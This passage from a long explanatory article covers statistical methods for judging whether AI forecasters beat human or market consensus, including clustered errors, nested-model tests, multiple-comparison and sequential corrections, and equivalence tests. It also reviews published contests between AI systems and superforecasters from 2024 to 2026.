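In the example, the multiplier falls from 3.46 to 3.03 and the statistic falls to 0.76, well below the critical value of 2.20. Two equally good forecasters would produce a gap at least this large nearly half the time. If the average and the long-run variance stayed the same, the AI's lead would become significant after about 62 quarters, or more than 15 years, but the analysts' bias is unlikely to stay constant for that long.

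When horizons are long and records are short, the estimate of ω² can also be negative, which leaves the statistic undefined. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, simulated forecasts six periods ahead and got a negative estimate about 20% of the time with 16 forecasts and over 40% of the time with eight. Diebold and Mariano had suggested treating a negative estimate as zero, but this makes any gap count as significant and so produces false discoveries. A variance estimator that Coroneo and Iacone proposed in 2016 did best in the simulations. But Coroneo and Iacone (2025), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, show that the Diebold–Mariano test detects a real gap less often when the dependence between loss differences is stronger.

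This problem especially affects AI forecasters, because few have a record longer than two or three years. A test of year-ahead forecasts would then have perhaps two outcomes that don't overlap.

### Forecasts, not models

Diebold stresses that the test compares forecasts, not the models behind them. It assumes only that the mean, variance and covariances of the loss differences stay stable over time, so it can be used without knowing how the forecasts were made. It therefore suits comparisons between an AI and a human consensus, because nobody can write down the model behind a crowd or a market price.

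The result therefore applies to the forecasts in the record. If a developer switches to a newer language model halfway through, the average loss difference may not describe either version. Diebold recommends plotting the differences over time and looking for drifts and jumps, which would show such a change.

Diebold's main complaint is about researchers who use the test to choose between models. They fit two models to early data, forecast the later data and compare the errors. He argues that methods which fit both models to all the data are more likely to find the better one, and that holding some data back gives much less protection against overfitting than people think.

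This advice is hard to apply to a language model. Nobody can refit the model for the comparison, and its training text may include the outcomes, so accuracy on past events is weak evidence of forecasting skill. Live forecasts are the cleanest evidence, and the Diebold–Mariano test is a reasonable way to compare them with the consensus.

### Question sets

Most AI contests use a set of separate questions instead of one long series. If the questions are unrelated, the covariances disappear and the test becomes a paired t-test:

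t = d̄/(s/√n)

where s is the standard deviation of the loss differences and n is the number of questions.

Pairing matters a great deal here. A question that surprises the crowd usually surprises the AI too, and subtracting one score from the other removes that shared difficulty. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to testing language models, gives the formula for the standard deviation of a difference:

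s² = s_A² + s_B² − 2·r·s_A·s_B

Suppose the AI's and the crowd's Brier scores each have a standard deviation of 0.20 and their correlation, r, is 0.875, which is plausible if the two mostly agree. Then s, the standard deviation of the difference between their scores on each question, is 0.10. Someone who compared the two averages as if they came from different questions would use 0.28 instead, and would need eight times as many questions to detect the same gap.

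The bootstrap uses resampling instead of the formula. A researcher subtracts d̄ from every loss difference, which makes the two forecasters equal on average. A computer then draws n of these adjusted differences at random, allowing repeats, records their average, and does this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of those averages that are at least as far from zero as the real d̄. Alur and colleagues tested their system with this kind of bootstrap, and ForecastBench also uses one.

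Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average over many questions, where the t-test gives practically the same answer. The bootstrap is more useful for measures whose standard error has no convenient formula, such as a skill score or a median.

Both methods can fail badly when the result depends on rare, large losses. Suppose a market correctly gives each of 20 unrelated events a 95% chance, and an AI gives each 99%. The AI's expected Brier score is worse by 0.0016 per question. But there is a 36% chance that all 20 events happen, and then the AI's score is better by 0.0024 on every question. The differences don't vary, so the t-statistic is infinite. Every bootstrap sample also shows the AI ahead by 0.0024, because the bootstrap can only resample outcomes that occurred.

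### Why related questions must be grouped

The t-test and the ordinary bootstrap treat each question as independent evidence. But ten questions about the same war are closer to one piece of evidence than ten, because one ceasefire may settle them all.

The usual remedy is a clustered standard error. Sort the questions into groups that share a cause, add up the deviations (d_i − d̄) within each group, and then

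clustered standard error = (1/n)·√(sum over groups of (group total)²)

If the differences within a group are unrelated, their deviations mostly cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error, but if they all deviate in the same direction, they add up and the standard error is larger. The bootstrap equivalent is to resample whole groups instead of single questions. When Miller did the calculation for a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error was three times the ordinary one.

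A rule of thumb gives the size of the loss in advance. With m questions per group and a correlation of ρ between loss differences in the same group, the design effect is

1 + (m − 1)·ρ

and dividing the number of questions by it gives the number of independent questions they are worth. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) works this out for groups of 25 with a correlation of only 0.1. The design effect is 3.4, so 1,000 questions are worth about 290. If the correlation between the AIA Forecaster's five dates for each market was 0.8, its 1,610 questions were worth about 380.

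An election is an extreme case. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares the company's forecasts for 16 races with Polymarket's prices, both from the day before the vote. An AI in either role would face the same problem. The superforecasters averaged a Brier score of 0.086 and Polymarket averaged 0.101. Those figures assume that Mary Peltola won in Alaska, where the race was too close to call when Good Judgment published. If Dan Sullivan won, the scores are 0.108 and 0.130.

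Five races account for the whole lead. The table gives the probability of a Democratic win and Polymarket's loss minus the superforecasters'.

| Race | Superforecasters | Polymarket | Loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 52% | 43% | 0.095 |
| South Carolina | 30% | 26% | 0.058 |
| Ohio | 85% | 74% | 0.045 |
| Michigan | 84% | 75% | 0.037 |
| Kansas | 55% | 53% | 0.018 |

The Democrat won all five races, and the superforecasters had been more optimistic about the Democrat each time. Their lead in those five adds up to 0.25, while their total lead over all 16 races is about 0.24 (16 × 0.015). On the other 11 races combined, the two were about even.

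When polls miss, they tend to miss in the same direction in many states. If the Democrats had done slightly worse, so that Iowa, Kansas and South Carolina stayed Republican and nothing else changed, Polymarket would have been ahead by about 0.004. The superforecasters may have had good reasons for their optimism about the Democrats, and they weren't more optimistic than Polymarket in every race. The published averages imply that they gave Peltola about a 68% chance, while Polymarket gave her about 73%. But we can't tell from one election whether they had good reasons or were lucky.

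With a correlation of 0.3 between races, the design effect is 5.5, so the 16 races carry about as much information as three independent ones. The clustered formula doesn't help if all 16 races form one group, because the deviations then add up to exactly zero and the formula gives a standard error of zero. Only data from more elections would settle whether the AI is significantly better than the consensus.

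### How many questions does a test need?

Before running a contest, a researcher can work out how many questions it needs. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a true average difference of δ,

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (s/δ)²

Detecting a difference of 0.01 in Brier score with a standard deviation of 0.10 takes 7.85 × 100, or about 785, independent questions. If the questions come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the number rises to about 1,490.

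The figures of 0.01 and 0.10 are more demanding of the AI than they look. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov show that on a question with true probability q, a market price b and an AI forecast p, the loss difference has a standard deviation of

2·|b − p|·√(q(1 − q))

If every event is really 50–50, the market is ten percentage points off on each one and the AI is exactly right, the AI's expected lead per question is 0.10², or 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.10. It therefore takes about 785 questions to confirm that a perfect forecaster beats this market. If the market is only five points off, the lead shrinks to 0.0025 and the number of questions rises to about 3,140.

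The same formula can be solved for the smallest lead that a contest is likely to detect. For Alur and colleagues' 76 market questions, with the same standard deviation of 0.10, that lead is 0.032. Their system's best lead over the market price on those questions was 0.021, and a test on 76 questions would miss a true lead of that size more than half the time.

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, which adds some of the noise. Averaging its score over several runs reduces this noise. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, running each question ten times instead of once lowers the smallest detectable gap in accuracy from 13.2 percentage points to 7.5. The scores should be averaged rather than the forecasts, because averaging ten forecasts creates a small crowd, which is a different forecaster.

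Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also simulated their contest, Foresight Arena, for 50 rounds of seven markets, or about 350 forecasts per agent. Three of the simulated agents based their forecasts on the true probabilities and not on the market price, so they really did know something the market didn't. They finished ahead of the market by 0.0034, 0.0041 and 0.0049, with p-values of 0.33, 0.28 and 0.18. A reader of those results alone would have had no reason to think that any of them was better than the market. (The simulated agents have the names of real models, but the names are placeholders.)

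Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that detecting a lead of 0.005 takes 5,567 forecasts, even with a one-sided test, which needs fewer than a two-sided one. That assumes the AI typically differs from the market by 15 points. The simulated agents' standard errors, about 0.0036, imply that the agents stayed closer to the market than that, so roughly 1,200 to 2,300 forecasts would have been enough. Either way, 350 forecasts were far too few. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also assume that the markets are independent, and they advise grouped standard errors when several markets concern the same election.

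### When the AI starts from the consensus

Many AI forecasters take the consensus as an input. The random forest that van Binsbergen and colleagues trained on analysts' forecasts is one example. Statisticians call the consensus and such a model nested, because the model becomes the consensus if the weights on all its other inputs are zero.

Nesting tilts the ordinary test against the AI. Suppose the other inputs are useless. The model still has to estimate their weights from past data, and the estimates will not be exactly zero, so the model adds random changes to a forecast that needed none. Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, show that these changes raise its squared error by the average squared gap between the two forecasts. With c for the consensus, a for the AI's forecast and y for the outcome, they therefore add the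 gap back:

adjusted difference = (y − c)² − [(y − a)² − (c − a)²]

The researcher averages this over all the questions, divides by its standard error and compares the result with 1.645, for a one-sided test at the 5% level. (The standard error has to allow for overlapping forecasts, as in the Diebold–Mariano test.)

Suppose an AI starts from the corrected consensus in the earnings example, which has a squared error of 1.00, and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 cents. Its squared error is 1.25, so the ordinary difference is −0.25. The average squared gap is 0.25, so the adjusted difference is zero, which is correct because the AI added no information. Suppose instead that the AI's changes also contain foresight with a standard deviation of 0.4 cents. Its squared error is then 1.09 and the average squared gap is 0.41, so the adjusted difference is 1.00 − (1.09 − 0.41), or 0.32.

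Clark and West simulated 48 set-ups with nested models in which the larger model was no better than the smaller one. The ordinary test should have raised a false alarm 10% of the time, but it typically did so less than 1% of the time. A test that strict will also miss many real improvements. The adjusted version typically raised a false alarm about 8% of the time.

But the adjusted test detects useful information in the AI's inputs, whether or not its forecasts use that information well. In the last example, the AI's squared error is 1.09 and the consensus's is 1.00, so anyone who used the AI's forecasts would be worse off, yet the Clark–West test will favour the AI if there are enough questions. Clark and West point out that their statistic is equivalent to a test of whether the consensus encompasses the AI.

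*Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (Giacomini and White, 2003) argues instead that a test should count the AI's noise against it, because people choosing a forecaster care about its future errors, including those that come from badly estimated weights. Each position seems right for a different purpose. A firm that will use the AI's forecast as is should look at the unadjusted difference, while a researcher who wants to know whether the AI has found information the consensus lacks should use the adjusted one.

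Clark and West derived their theory for linear models, but the arithmetic of the squared gap between forecasts is the same for a language model that sees the market price in its prompt. If the price is already the best forecast, a model that randomly moves it by five points will have a Brier score 0.0025 worse than the price on average.

### When the better forecaster depends on conditions

An average difference near zero can mean that two forecasters are equally good, or that each is better under different conditions. Suppose an AI beats the consensus by an average of 0.03 on 100 questions from calm periods and loses by an average of 0.03 on 100 questions from turbulent ones, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.10 within each set. The overall average difference is zero, so the Diebold–Mariano statistic is also zero.

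Giacomini and White test a stricter null hypothesis, that nothing known when the forecasts are made can predict which forecaster will do better. The researcher chooses the conditions to check. When the conditions divide the questions into separate sets, as here, the statistic for single-period forecasts is easy to work out. For each set, square the sum of the loss differences and divide by the sum of their squares, then add the results:

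3²/1.09 + (−3)²/1.09 = 16.5

If the null hypothesis is true, this statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per set. With two sets, the critical value at the 5% level is 5.99, so we can clearly reject the null hypothesis.

The test also gives a rule for choosing a forecaster. You regress past loss differences on the conditions, use today's conditions to predict the next difference, and choose the forecaster with the lower expected loss. In the example, that means using the AI in calm periods and the consensus in turbulent ones. A similar rule may make sense for company earnings, since the advantage of Ham's machine-learning models over analysts dipped around the end of recessions.

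The result depends on which conditions the researcher picks. The test may detect no difference if the list omits a condition that matters, and Giacomini and White warn that a long list of irrelevant conditions also weakens it. The conditions must also be observable before the forecast. "Turbulent", for example, must mean something like high volatility in the previous week, because nobody can choose a forecaster based on turbulence that hasn't happened yet.

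### Finding out why the AI won

None of these tests can show why an AI beat a biased consensus, and the significance level can even be misleading about the reason. The table gives the average value of each test's statistic for the earnings example with 600 independent companies. The rows are the consensus plus 0.01 cents, the AI that knows less than the analysts, and the AI that has the same gap in knowledge but foresees some of what surprises the analysts.

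| Forecast | Equal accuracy, raw consensus | Equal accuracy, corrected consensus | Clark–West, corrected consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus + 0.01 | 16.3 | −8.1 | 0 |
| AI that knows less | 2.9 | −5.8 | 0 |
| AI that foresees some surprises | 4.8 | −1.8 | 5.9 |

All three beat the raw consensus significantly, and the forecast that is almost identical to the consensus has the most significant result. Adding 0.01 cents to the consensus lowers the squared error by only 0.013, but the improvement is so consistent that about 18 companies are enough to detect it. The AI with less information lowers the squared error by 0.20 but needs about 580 companies, because its own errors make the differences much noisier. A tiny p-value against a biased consensus may therefore mean only that the forecast differs slightly from the consensus in the right direction every time.

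In a second test, against the corrected consensus, the forecasts in the first two rows are both significantly worse. The correction can use only data available before each forecast, so it can't come from the same 600 companies.

The second test alone would undervalue the AI in the last row, which has information of its own. Only the Clark–West column distinguishes it from the other two. Together, the three results show whether the AI is more accurate than the published number, whether it is more accurate than a simple correction of that number, and whether it has information that would improve the correction.

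## What changes when many AIs are tested, or results are read as they arrive?

When many AIs compete against one consensus, the best of them will usually beat it by luck, even if none is really better. Reading the results as they arrive has a similar effect, because each look is another chance to mistake a lucky lead for skill. An ordinary significance test assumes one AI, chosen in advance, and one look at the data.

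### How the best of many wins by luck

Suppose 100 AIs are each exactly as accurate as the market, and each answers 400 questions. If the loss differences have a standard deviation of 0.10, each AI's average lead over the market has a standard error of 0.10/√400, or 0.005. If the measured leads are independent and normally distributed, the largest of the 100 will on average be 2.5 standard errors above zero. The top AI will therefore typically seem to lead by 0.0125, with a p-value of about 0.01 if someone tests it as though it were the only entrant.

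A two-sided test at the 5% level wrongly puts an AI ahead 2.5% of the time. With N independent AIs, the chance that this happens to at least one is 1 − 0.975^N, which is 40% for 20 AIs and 92% for 100. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a respondent who expected this of a benchmark that tests several systems every two weeks: "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance."

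The measured leads of real AIs aren't independent, since many AIs use the same language models and all are compared with the same market price. If the leads of any two AIs have a correlation of 0.5, the top one of 100 will be about 0.009 ahead on average, instead of 0.0125 if the leads were independent.

*A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (White, 2000) compares the problem to a newsletter scam. A swindler tells half of 10,240 people that the stock market will rise next week and the other half that it will fall. Each week he repeats this with only the people who got the right forecast. After ten weeks, ten people have seen ten correct forecasts in a row and may pay for the next one.

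The winner's score is also too high on average, even when the winner is good. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated this inflation for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks on which 173 models had scores. The two leaders had each solved 79.2% of the tasks, and the estimated inflation was 0.9 percentage points. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Unlike a fixed set of tasks, forecasting contests keep getting new questions, so they can easily check a winner on questions where last season's luck doesn't carry over.

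### Correcting for the number of AIs

The oldest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 100 AIs and a 0.05 level, each AI needs a p-value below 0.0005. This is stricter than necessary when the AIs resemble one another, because the correction counts 50 near-copies of one model as 50 separate chances of a false positive.

White's Reality Check tests whether the best AI found in a search beats the consensus by more than luck would explain. It extends the bootstrap for a single AI. The computer again adjusts the scores so that every AI matches the consensus on average, then resamples the questions thousands of times. Each resample uses the same questions for all the AIs, and the computer records only the largest average lead. The p-value is the share of these recorded leads that are at least as big as the best AI's actual lead.

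Because every AI gets the same draw, the leads of nearly identical AIs rise and fall together, so including more of them adds little to the maximum lead. For the 100 independent AIs above, a top lead of 0.0125 has a p-value of about 0.46, so it is not evidence of skill.

A Reality Check needs the results of every system that anyone tried. If a developer tests 50 prompts on past questions and publishes only the best, nobody else can run the test without the other 49 results. The test was designed for searches like Ham's comparison of 3,024 earnings models, where the researcher had all the results.

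White's test also treats every AI as equal to the consensus, even those that are plainly worse, so adding 90 much worse entries makes a good one harder to recognise. In 2005 Peter Hansen proposed a test for superior predictive ability that has the same purpose but divides each AI's lead by that lead's standard error, so that a few very erratic entries can't dominate the maximum. It also stops treating an AI as equal to the consensus once its record is clearly worse, which with 400 questions means about 1.9 standard errors behind. If 90 of the 100 AIs are that far behind, the p-value for the same top lead falls from 0.46 to about 0.06.

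Counting the AIs that are ahead can't replace such a test. In the data set used in *Replicating Hansen & Lunde (2005)*, 187 of 329 models of market volatility had a smaller average squared error than a standard benchmark model. That could happen even if none of them were really better.

*The Model Confidence Set* (Hansen, Lunde and Nason, 2011) describes a way to identify which forecasters could still be the best when there is no natural baseline. The researcher tests whether all the forecasters are equally accurate, removes the worst if they are not, and repeats until the test finds no difference. The remaining set contains the best forecaster with a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%. If the data are uninformative, nearly every forecaster remains. The researcher can include the consensus as one of the forecasters, and if it remains in the set, the data can't rule out that it is the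 best.

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is for people who want a list of all the AIs that differ from the consensus and can accept a few mistakes in it. Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false claim. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, limit the expected share of false claims among all the claims made. To keep that share below 5% with m tests, sort the p-values from smallest to largest and find the last one that satisfies

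p-value number i ≤ 0.05 × i/m

Benjamini and Hochberg's method ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 × its rank ÷ the number of tests, and accepts that result and all those before it. They apply it to a trial of two heart-attack treatments with 15 comparisons, nine of which had p-values below 0.05. Bonferroni's threshold of 0.0033 leaves three, and their method leaves four, because the fourth p-value, 0.0095, is below 0.05 × 4/15, or 0.013. The fourth result was lower mortality, the trial's most important finding. Their proof assumes independent tests, and tests of AIs answering the same questions aren't independent, though later work extended the proof to some kinds of positive correlation.

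### The 527 entries on ForecastBench

*The copier line* applies this correction to the ForecastBench leaderboard as it stood on 11 August 2026. It compares 527 entries, each with at least 50 resolved market questions, with the market price on the day forecasts were due. After the correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better.

Without the correction, two entries were ahead of the market. Cassi's Brier score was better than the market's by 0.0220 (95% confidence interval 0.0055 to 0.0403, p = 0.004), and the superforecasters' median was better by 0.0173 (0.0016 to 0.0354, p = 0.017). The p-values appear to be one-sided, so two-sided ones would be about twice as large. Cassi's result was far from passing the correction, because with 527 tests a p-value of 0.004 passes only if at least 43 entries have p-values of 0.004 or less.

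Luck could explain the two entries that passed an uncorrected test, even if we count only the 90 that might be as good as the market. The other 437 of the 527 entries had confidence intervals entirely on the losing side. If all 90 were exactly as good as the market, about two would pass by luck. If they were also independent, there would be a 30% chance that the best of them had a p-value of 0.004 or lower.

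*The copier line* still gives weight to the two results, because other people had named both entries before the analysis. A p-value of 0.004 means that an entry with no real lead would do this well four times in 1,000, provided nobody picked it for having done well. Searching 527 entries and reporting the best breaks that condition, but testing two entries that others have already named does not. The Bonferroni threshold for two tests is 0.025, and both p-values are below it.

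This argument is much stronger for the superforecasters than for Cassi. Karger and colleagues chose the superforecasters as the human benchmark in 2024, before any question had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute named Cassi, out of hundreds of entries, in July 2026 because Cassi had just overtaken the superforecasters on market questions. The August test reuses the questions that gave Cassi its lead. A clean test would count only questions that resolved after the July announcement.

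### Why repeated looks produce false alarms

ForecastBench adds new questions and outcomes every night, according to the research group Epoch AI, and anyone can read the ranking on any day. An AI's market score first passed the superforecasters' on 29 June 2026. People tend to write about the ranking only when an AI moves ahead, so the timing of the announcement depends on the result.

Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated the effect of checking results early, using two equally good forecasters and 600 questions. A test at the 5% level should give a false positive 5% of the time. When they also tested after 150, 300 and 450 questions and stopped at the first significant result, the rate was 12%. More checks raised it to as much as 15%. If checking continues without limit, a false positive is eventually certain.

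The simplest solution is to set the test date in advance and ignore the leaderboard until then. That is hard in a contest that never ends, and Henzi and Ziegel point out that people often break the rule without noticing, for example by trying a method on a small part of the data and continuing only if the results look promising.

### Betting against the consensus

Sequential tests remain valid no matter how many times the results are checked. Most of them use an e-value, which can be understood as the amount of money a bettor has now. The bettor starts with $1 and bets on each question in turn that the AI is better than the consensus, reinvesting everything each time. The payoffs are set so that the bettor can't expect to gain if the consensus is at least as good as the AI.

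If the consensus is at least as good, the probability that the money ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. If it were higher, the bettor could plan to stop at $20 and expect to end with more than $1, which the payoffs rule out. So anyone can check the total every day and, on the day the total reaches $20, reject the claim that the consensus is at least as good, at the 5% level.

For the Brier score, the payoffs depend on the midpoint between the two forecasts, because the AI has the better expected score exactly when the true probability is on its side of the midpoint. The bettor also chooses a probability r on that side before the outcome is known. Henzi and Ziegel's formula then multiplies the money by

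r/midpoint if the event happens, and (1 − r)/(1 − midpoint) if it doesn't

The table shows four invented questions. In each, r is halfway between the midpoint and the AI's forecast, a choice Henzi and Ziegel used for rain forecasts.

| Consensus | AI | Midpoint | r | Event happened? | Multiply by | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 70% | 75% | Yes | 1.071 | $1.07 |
| 50% | 30% | 40% | 35% | No | 1.083 | $1.16 |
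| 70% | 90% | 80% | 85% | No | 0.750 | $0.87 |
| 20% | 40% | 30% | 35% | Yes | 1.167 | $1.02 |

The AI was closer than the consensus on three of the four questions, but its confident miss on the third erased the earlier gains. On the first question, the bettor's dollar would be worth about 98 cents on average (0.6 × 1.071 + 0.4 × 0.833) if the consensus forecast of 60% were right, and about $1.02 if the AI's 80% were right.

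A test that lets you look at the results at any time has less statistical power than one with a fixed date. If every question is like the first and the AI is always right, the money takes about 160 questions on average to reach $20. An ordinary one-sided test with a fixed date would have an 80% chance of detecting the AI's lead with about 100 questions.

Henzi and Ziegel's null hypothesis is that the consensus is at least as good as the AI on every question, so rejecting it shows only that the AI was better on some of them. Most contests are meant to find out which forecaster is better on average, and Choe and Ramdas (2021) test this in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*. They also provide a confidence sequence, a running interval for the average loss difference that stays valid however often people check it.

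Choe and Ramdas applied it to 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019, comparing FiveThirtyEight's statistical forecasts with Las Vegas betting odds. The odds were better on average, but the interval did not consistently favor them until after about 10,000 games. Someone checking the ordinary test daily would have had hundreds of chances to declare a winner before then.

The betting scheme assumes that each outcome arrives before the next bet. If forecasts are due every week and the outcomes come four weeks later, the bettor needs four separate pots and reinvests each one every fourth week. The average of the four pots can't replace the single total without an adjustment. Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, describe one valid rule, which averages the highest value each pot has reached and multiplies the threshold by e ×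 ln(4), raising it from $20 to about $75. For monthly forecasts a year ahead, with 12 pots, the threshold is about $135.

Grob and colleagues used e-values to check whether inflation models gave calibrated probabilities. They found that the models failed in episodes, such as the US financial crisis and, in the euro area, the jump in inflation after the pandemic, and that tests on the whole period often missed these failures. Errors in opposite directions can cancel over a long record. This could also happen with a consensus whose bias changes sign, so a running total may show when an AI's advantage appeared and when it stopped.

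When questions resolve together, such as ten about one war, the bettor splits the money equally among the ten bets, because an average of e-values is still an e-value however closely the questions are related. For contests with many AIs whose results are checked repeatedly, *Sequential model confidence sets* (2024) combines Choe and Ramdas's method with the Model Confidence Set, so that the list of possible best forecasters stays valid as it changes with new outcomes.

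### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "equal"

The Forecasting Research Institute called several AIs "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters, which, according to a footnote, meant that its test could not reject equal accuracy. The p-value for Cassi was 0.41. Failing to reject equal accuracy isn't evidence of it, since a test on a small sample can miss a large gap.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that two forecasters perform about equally well. The researcher first fixes a margin, the largest difference in score that wouldn't matter in practice, and then tries to reject the hypothesis that the real difference is at least that large. This takes two one-sided tests, one for each direction, which together amount to checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the average loss difference lies entirely within the margin.

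The three contests below, each between an AI and a consensus, are invented. They use a margin of 0.01 in Brier score and loss differences with a standard deviation of 0.10. A negative lead means the consensus was ahead.

| Questions | AI's average lead | 90% confidence interval | Significantly different? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.002 | −0.019 to 0.015 | No | No |
| 1,600 | −0.002 | −0.006 to 0.002 | No | Yes |
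| 6,400 | −0.004 | −0.006 to −0.002 | Yes | Yes |

The first two contests have the same average, and an ordinary test shows no difference in either. But the first is too small to distinguish a tie from a gap of 0.015, so only the second supports a claim of parity. In the third, the consensus is definitely better, but by too little to matter.

If two forecasters really are equal, a test needs about 860 independent questions to have an 80% chance of showing that they are equivalent within a margin of 0.01. With a margin of 0.005, it needs about 3,400. A firm that only wants to know whether a cheap AI is no worse than its experts can test in one direction, which takes about 620 questions at the 0.01 margin.

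The margin for treating two forecasters as equal has to be published before the results, because anyone who sees the interval first can choose a margin just wide enough to contain it. The margin also has to be small. In the first round of ForecastBench, the public's median forecast scored 0.025 worse than the superforecasters', so a test with a margin of 0.03 could have counted the two as equal.

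Even an AI proven to tie with a biased market can be worse than the same market with its bias corrected. In the earlier example of 200 events, a copier with no information of its own improved on the biased market by 0.017. An AI equivalent to that market within 0.01 would still be at least 0.007 worse than the corrected consensus.

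## What have the recent contests between AI and human forecasters shown?

The best AI systems caught up with expert human forecasters in 2026, or came very close. Experts clearly beat the AI systems in most contests in 2024 and 2025, but in 2026 the gap was small enough to be due to chance. No contest has shown that an AI is better than the experts. The strength of the evidence for a tie depends on who the human forecasters were, how the organisers scored both sides and how many questions both sides answered.

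### The claims of 2024

In 2024 four groups of researchers reported that language models could forecast about as well as human crowds, or better. That September FutureSearch, which builds AI forecasters, criticised all four papers. It acknowledged a conflict of interest, since its own product would lose much of its value if a few prompts to a chatbot were enough to forecast well.

In the paper that FutureSearch rated highest, Halawi and colleagues tested a system that looked up news before forecasting on roughly 900 questions. The baseline and the score were both sound, and the human crowd did better, with an average Brier score of 0.149 against the system's 0.179. The abstract described the system as close to the crowd, but the gap of 0.030 is bigger than the one between the public and the superforecasters in the first round of ForecastBench (0.025). With that many questions, the gap is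 very unlikely to be luck.

Schoenegger and colleagues took the median answer of 12 language models on 31 questions and found no significant difference from a human crowd. They then tested for equivalence with a margin of 0.081 in Brier score. The crowd scored 0.19, so a forecaster who answered 50% to every question would also have fallen within the margin, with a score of 0.25. Even if the differences in Brier score between the models and the crowd had a standard deviation of only 0.10 across questions, a test on 31 questions would probably miss any gap smaller than about 0.035.

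Phan and colleagues described a forecasting system built from two GPT-4o prompts as superhuman. According to FutureSearch, it beat the crowd only after a formula had adjusted its probabilities. The crowd's forecasts were not adjusted, and FutureSearch suggested giving them the same treatment.

The fourth paper, by Hsieh and colleagues, used Manifold prices from 15 April 2024 as the human baseline, for questions that would resolve within two weeks. Many of these markets probably had few traders. The AI made its forecasts later, with a search filter that was supposed to hide articles published after that date. Any newer article that got past the filter gave the AI more recent news than the traders had.

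### Two baselines, two verdicts

In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) tested 12 newer models on 464 Metaculus questions from the second half of 2024. Each model read summaries of news articles and forecast every question five times. The best, OpenAI's o3, averaged a Brier score of 0.135 on the main set of 334 questions. Lu concluded that the leading models had overtaken the human crowd but were still far behind expert forecasters, who scored 0.0225.

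Neither half of this verdict is well supported. The crowd's score of 0.149 comes from Halawi's paper, which used different questions. Lu also cites the public's score of 0.121 from ForecastBench, which is better than o3's. Lu warns that scores from different question sets aren't directly comparable, but compares them anyway in the conclusion.

The expert comparison uses questions from the same tournament, 157 of which Metaculus had paid ten forecasters to answer. But the experts' 0.0225 is a median Brier score, while o3's 0.135 is a mean. The experts' mean was 0.157, worse than o3's, although the difference is only about one standard error and o3 answered more questions. On a second, smaller set, the experts averaged 0.122 and o3 0.138, a difference that is also too small to show which forecast better.

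A median Brier score hides the worst misses. The experts' median of 0.0225 is the score for putting 85% on the right answer, and it would stay the same however badly they did on their worst questions. The median also rewards exaggeration. If someone correctly believes that each of many events has an 85% chance, forecasting 85% gives them a median of 0.0225 and a mean of 0.1275. Forecasting 100% gives them a better median, zero, but a worse mean, 0.15.

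To prevent leaks from later articles, Lu collected the news for the second set on the day each question opened. o3 did about as well on that set as on the main one. The study is therefore decent evidence that models of 2025 were much better than those of 2023, several of which did no better than always answering 50%, but it can't show whether the 2025 models trailed the experts.

### The parity claim on ForecastBench

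In autumn 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported that superforecasters still outperformed every model on ForecastBench. In early July 2026, Astral Codex Ten estimated that AI would match the top human forecasters in about six months. Later that month, the Forecasting Research Institute replied that several systems had probably already matched them.

The AI systems were compared with the superforecasters' median forecast from July 2024, using a Brier score adjusted for question difficulty. A one-sided bootstrap test of the hypothesis that the AI and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave p-values of 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two systems from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

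De Neufville shows that the superforecasters still ranked first in the table that the institute posted with its claim. Each p-value is therefore presumably the chance that an equally good AI would trail them by at least as much. If the scores are roughly normal, Cassi trailed by about a quarter of a standard error and the other three by about one. Equally good forecasters would often be this far apart. But an AI that was really two standard errors worse would also trail by one or less about a sixth of the time, so the claim of parity is much stronger for Cassi than for the others.

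Cassi breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news on them, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to weigh their reasoning. On market questions, Cassi beat the market price by 0.0220 and the superforecasters beat it by 0.0173, according to the August figures in *The copier line*. The difference between these margins is about 0.4 standard errors, which is almost no evidence about whether Cassi or the superforecasters are better.

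ForecastBench also generates "dataset questions" from series such as share prices and economic statistics. In July, 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters on these questions in the preliminary leaderboard. That ranking can change quickly. According to Good Judgment, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on that leaderboard in March, but only one did in April, after more questions had resolved.

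Superforecasters are also an odd baseline for questions like these. Good Judgment points out that nobody would hire them to forecast next month's temperature in a city, because meteorologists have models for that. A good statistical model would be a more relevant baseline and harder to beat.

In *Not So Fast*, its reply to the parity claim, Good Judgment repeated its complaints that the superforecasters had answered only once, in 2024, and largely alone. It also objected that some of the market questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, were easy to answer from databases. In April, it had also complained that developers now know exactly where the dataset questions come from, something the superforecasters did not know in 2024.

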